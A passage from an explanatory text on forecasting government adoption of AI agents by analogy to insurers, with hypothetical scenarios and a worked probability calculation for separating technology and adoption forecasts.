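This can make a temporary limit look like a ceiling. Suppose insurers' AI agents can handle only claims with typed documents, and use levels off at 40% of claims in 2028. A forecaster would assume a 40% ceiling for government too. If a new model in 2029 can also handle handwritten letters and phone calls, insurers' use may climb to 80%, and a government agency that starts using agents that year would skip the plateau.

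The comparison can also be too optimistic. If an agency is still tied to a 2027 model in 2030, insurers' results with newer models would make its prospects look better than they are.

Constant change does not rule out analogy, since both sectors can buy the same new product. But the forecaster needs to define adoption by what the system does, as the question about agents does, and record which version produced each business figure. It also helps to forecast the technology and its adoption separately. For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that by 2028 agents can reliably complete most steps of a routine case. If they can, the forecaster expects 60% of agencies to pass in 2030, and otherwise 35%:

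0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 35% = 50%

The result matches the central estimate because the inputs were chosen to produce that match, but the forecast is now easier to update. If agents reach that standard in 2027, the estimate rises to 60% even if no agency has bought one yet.
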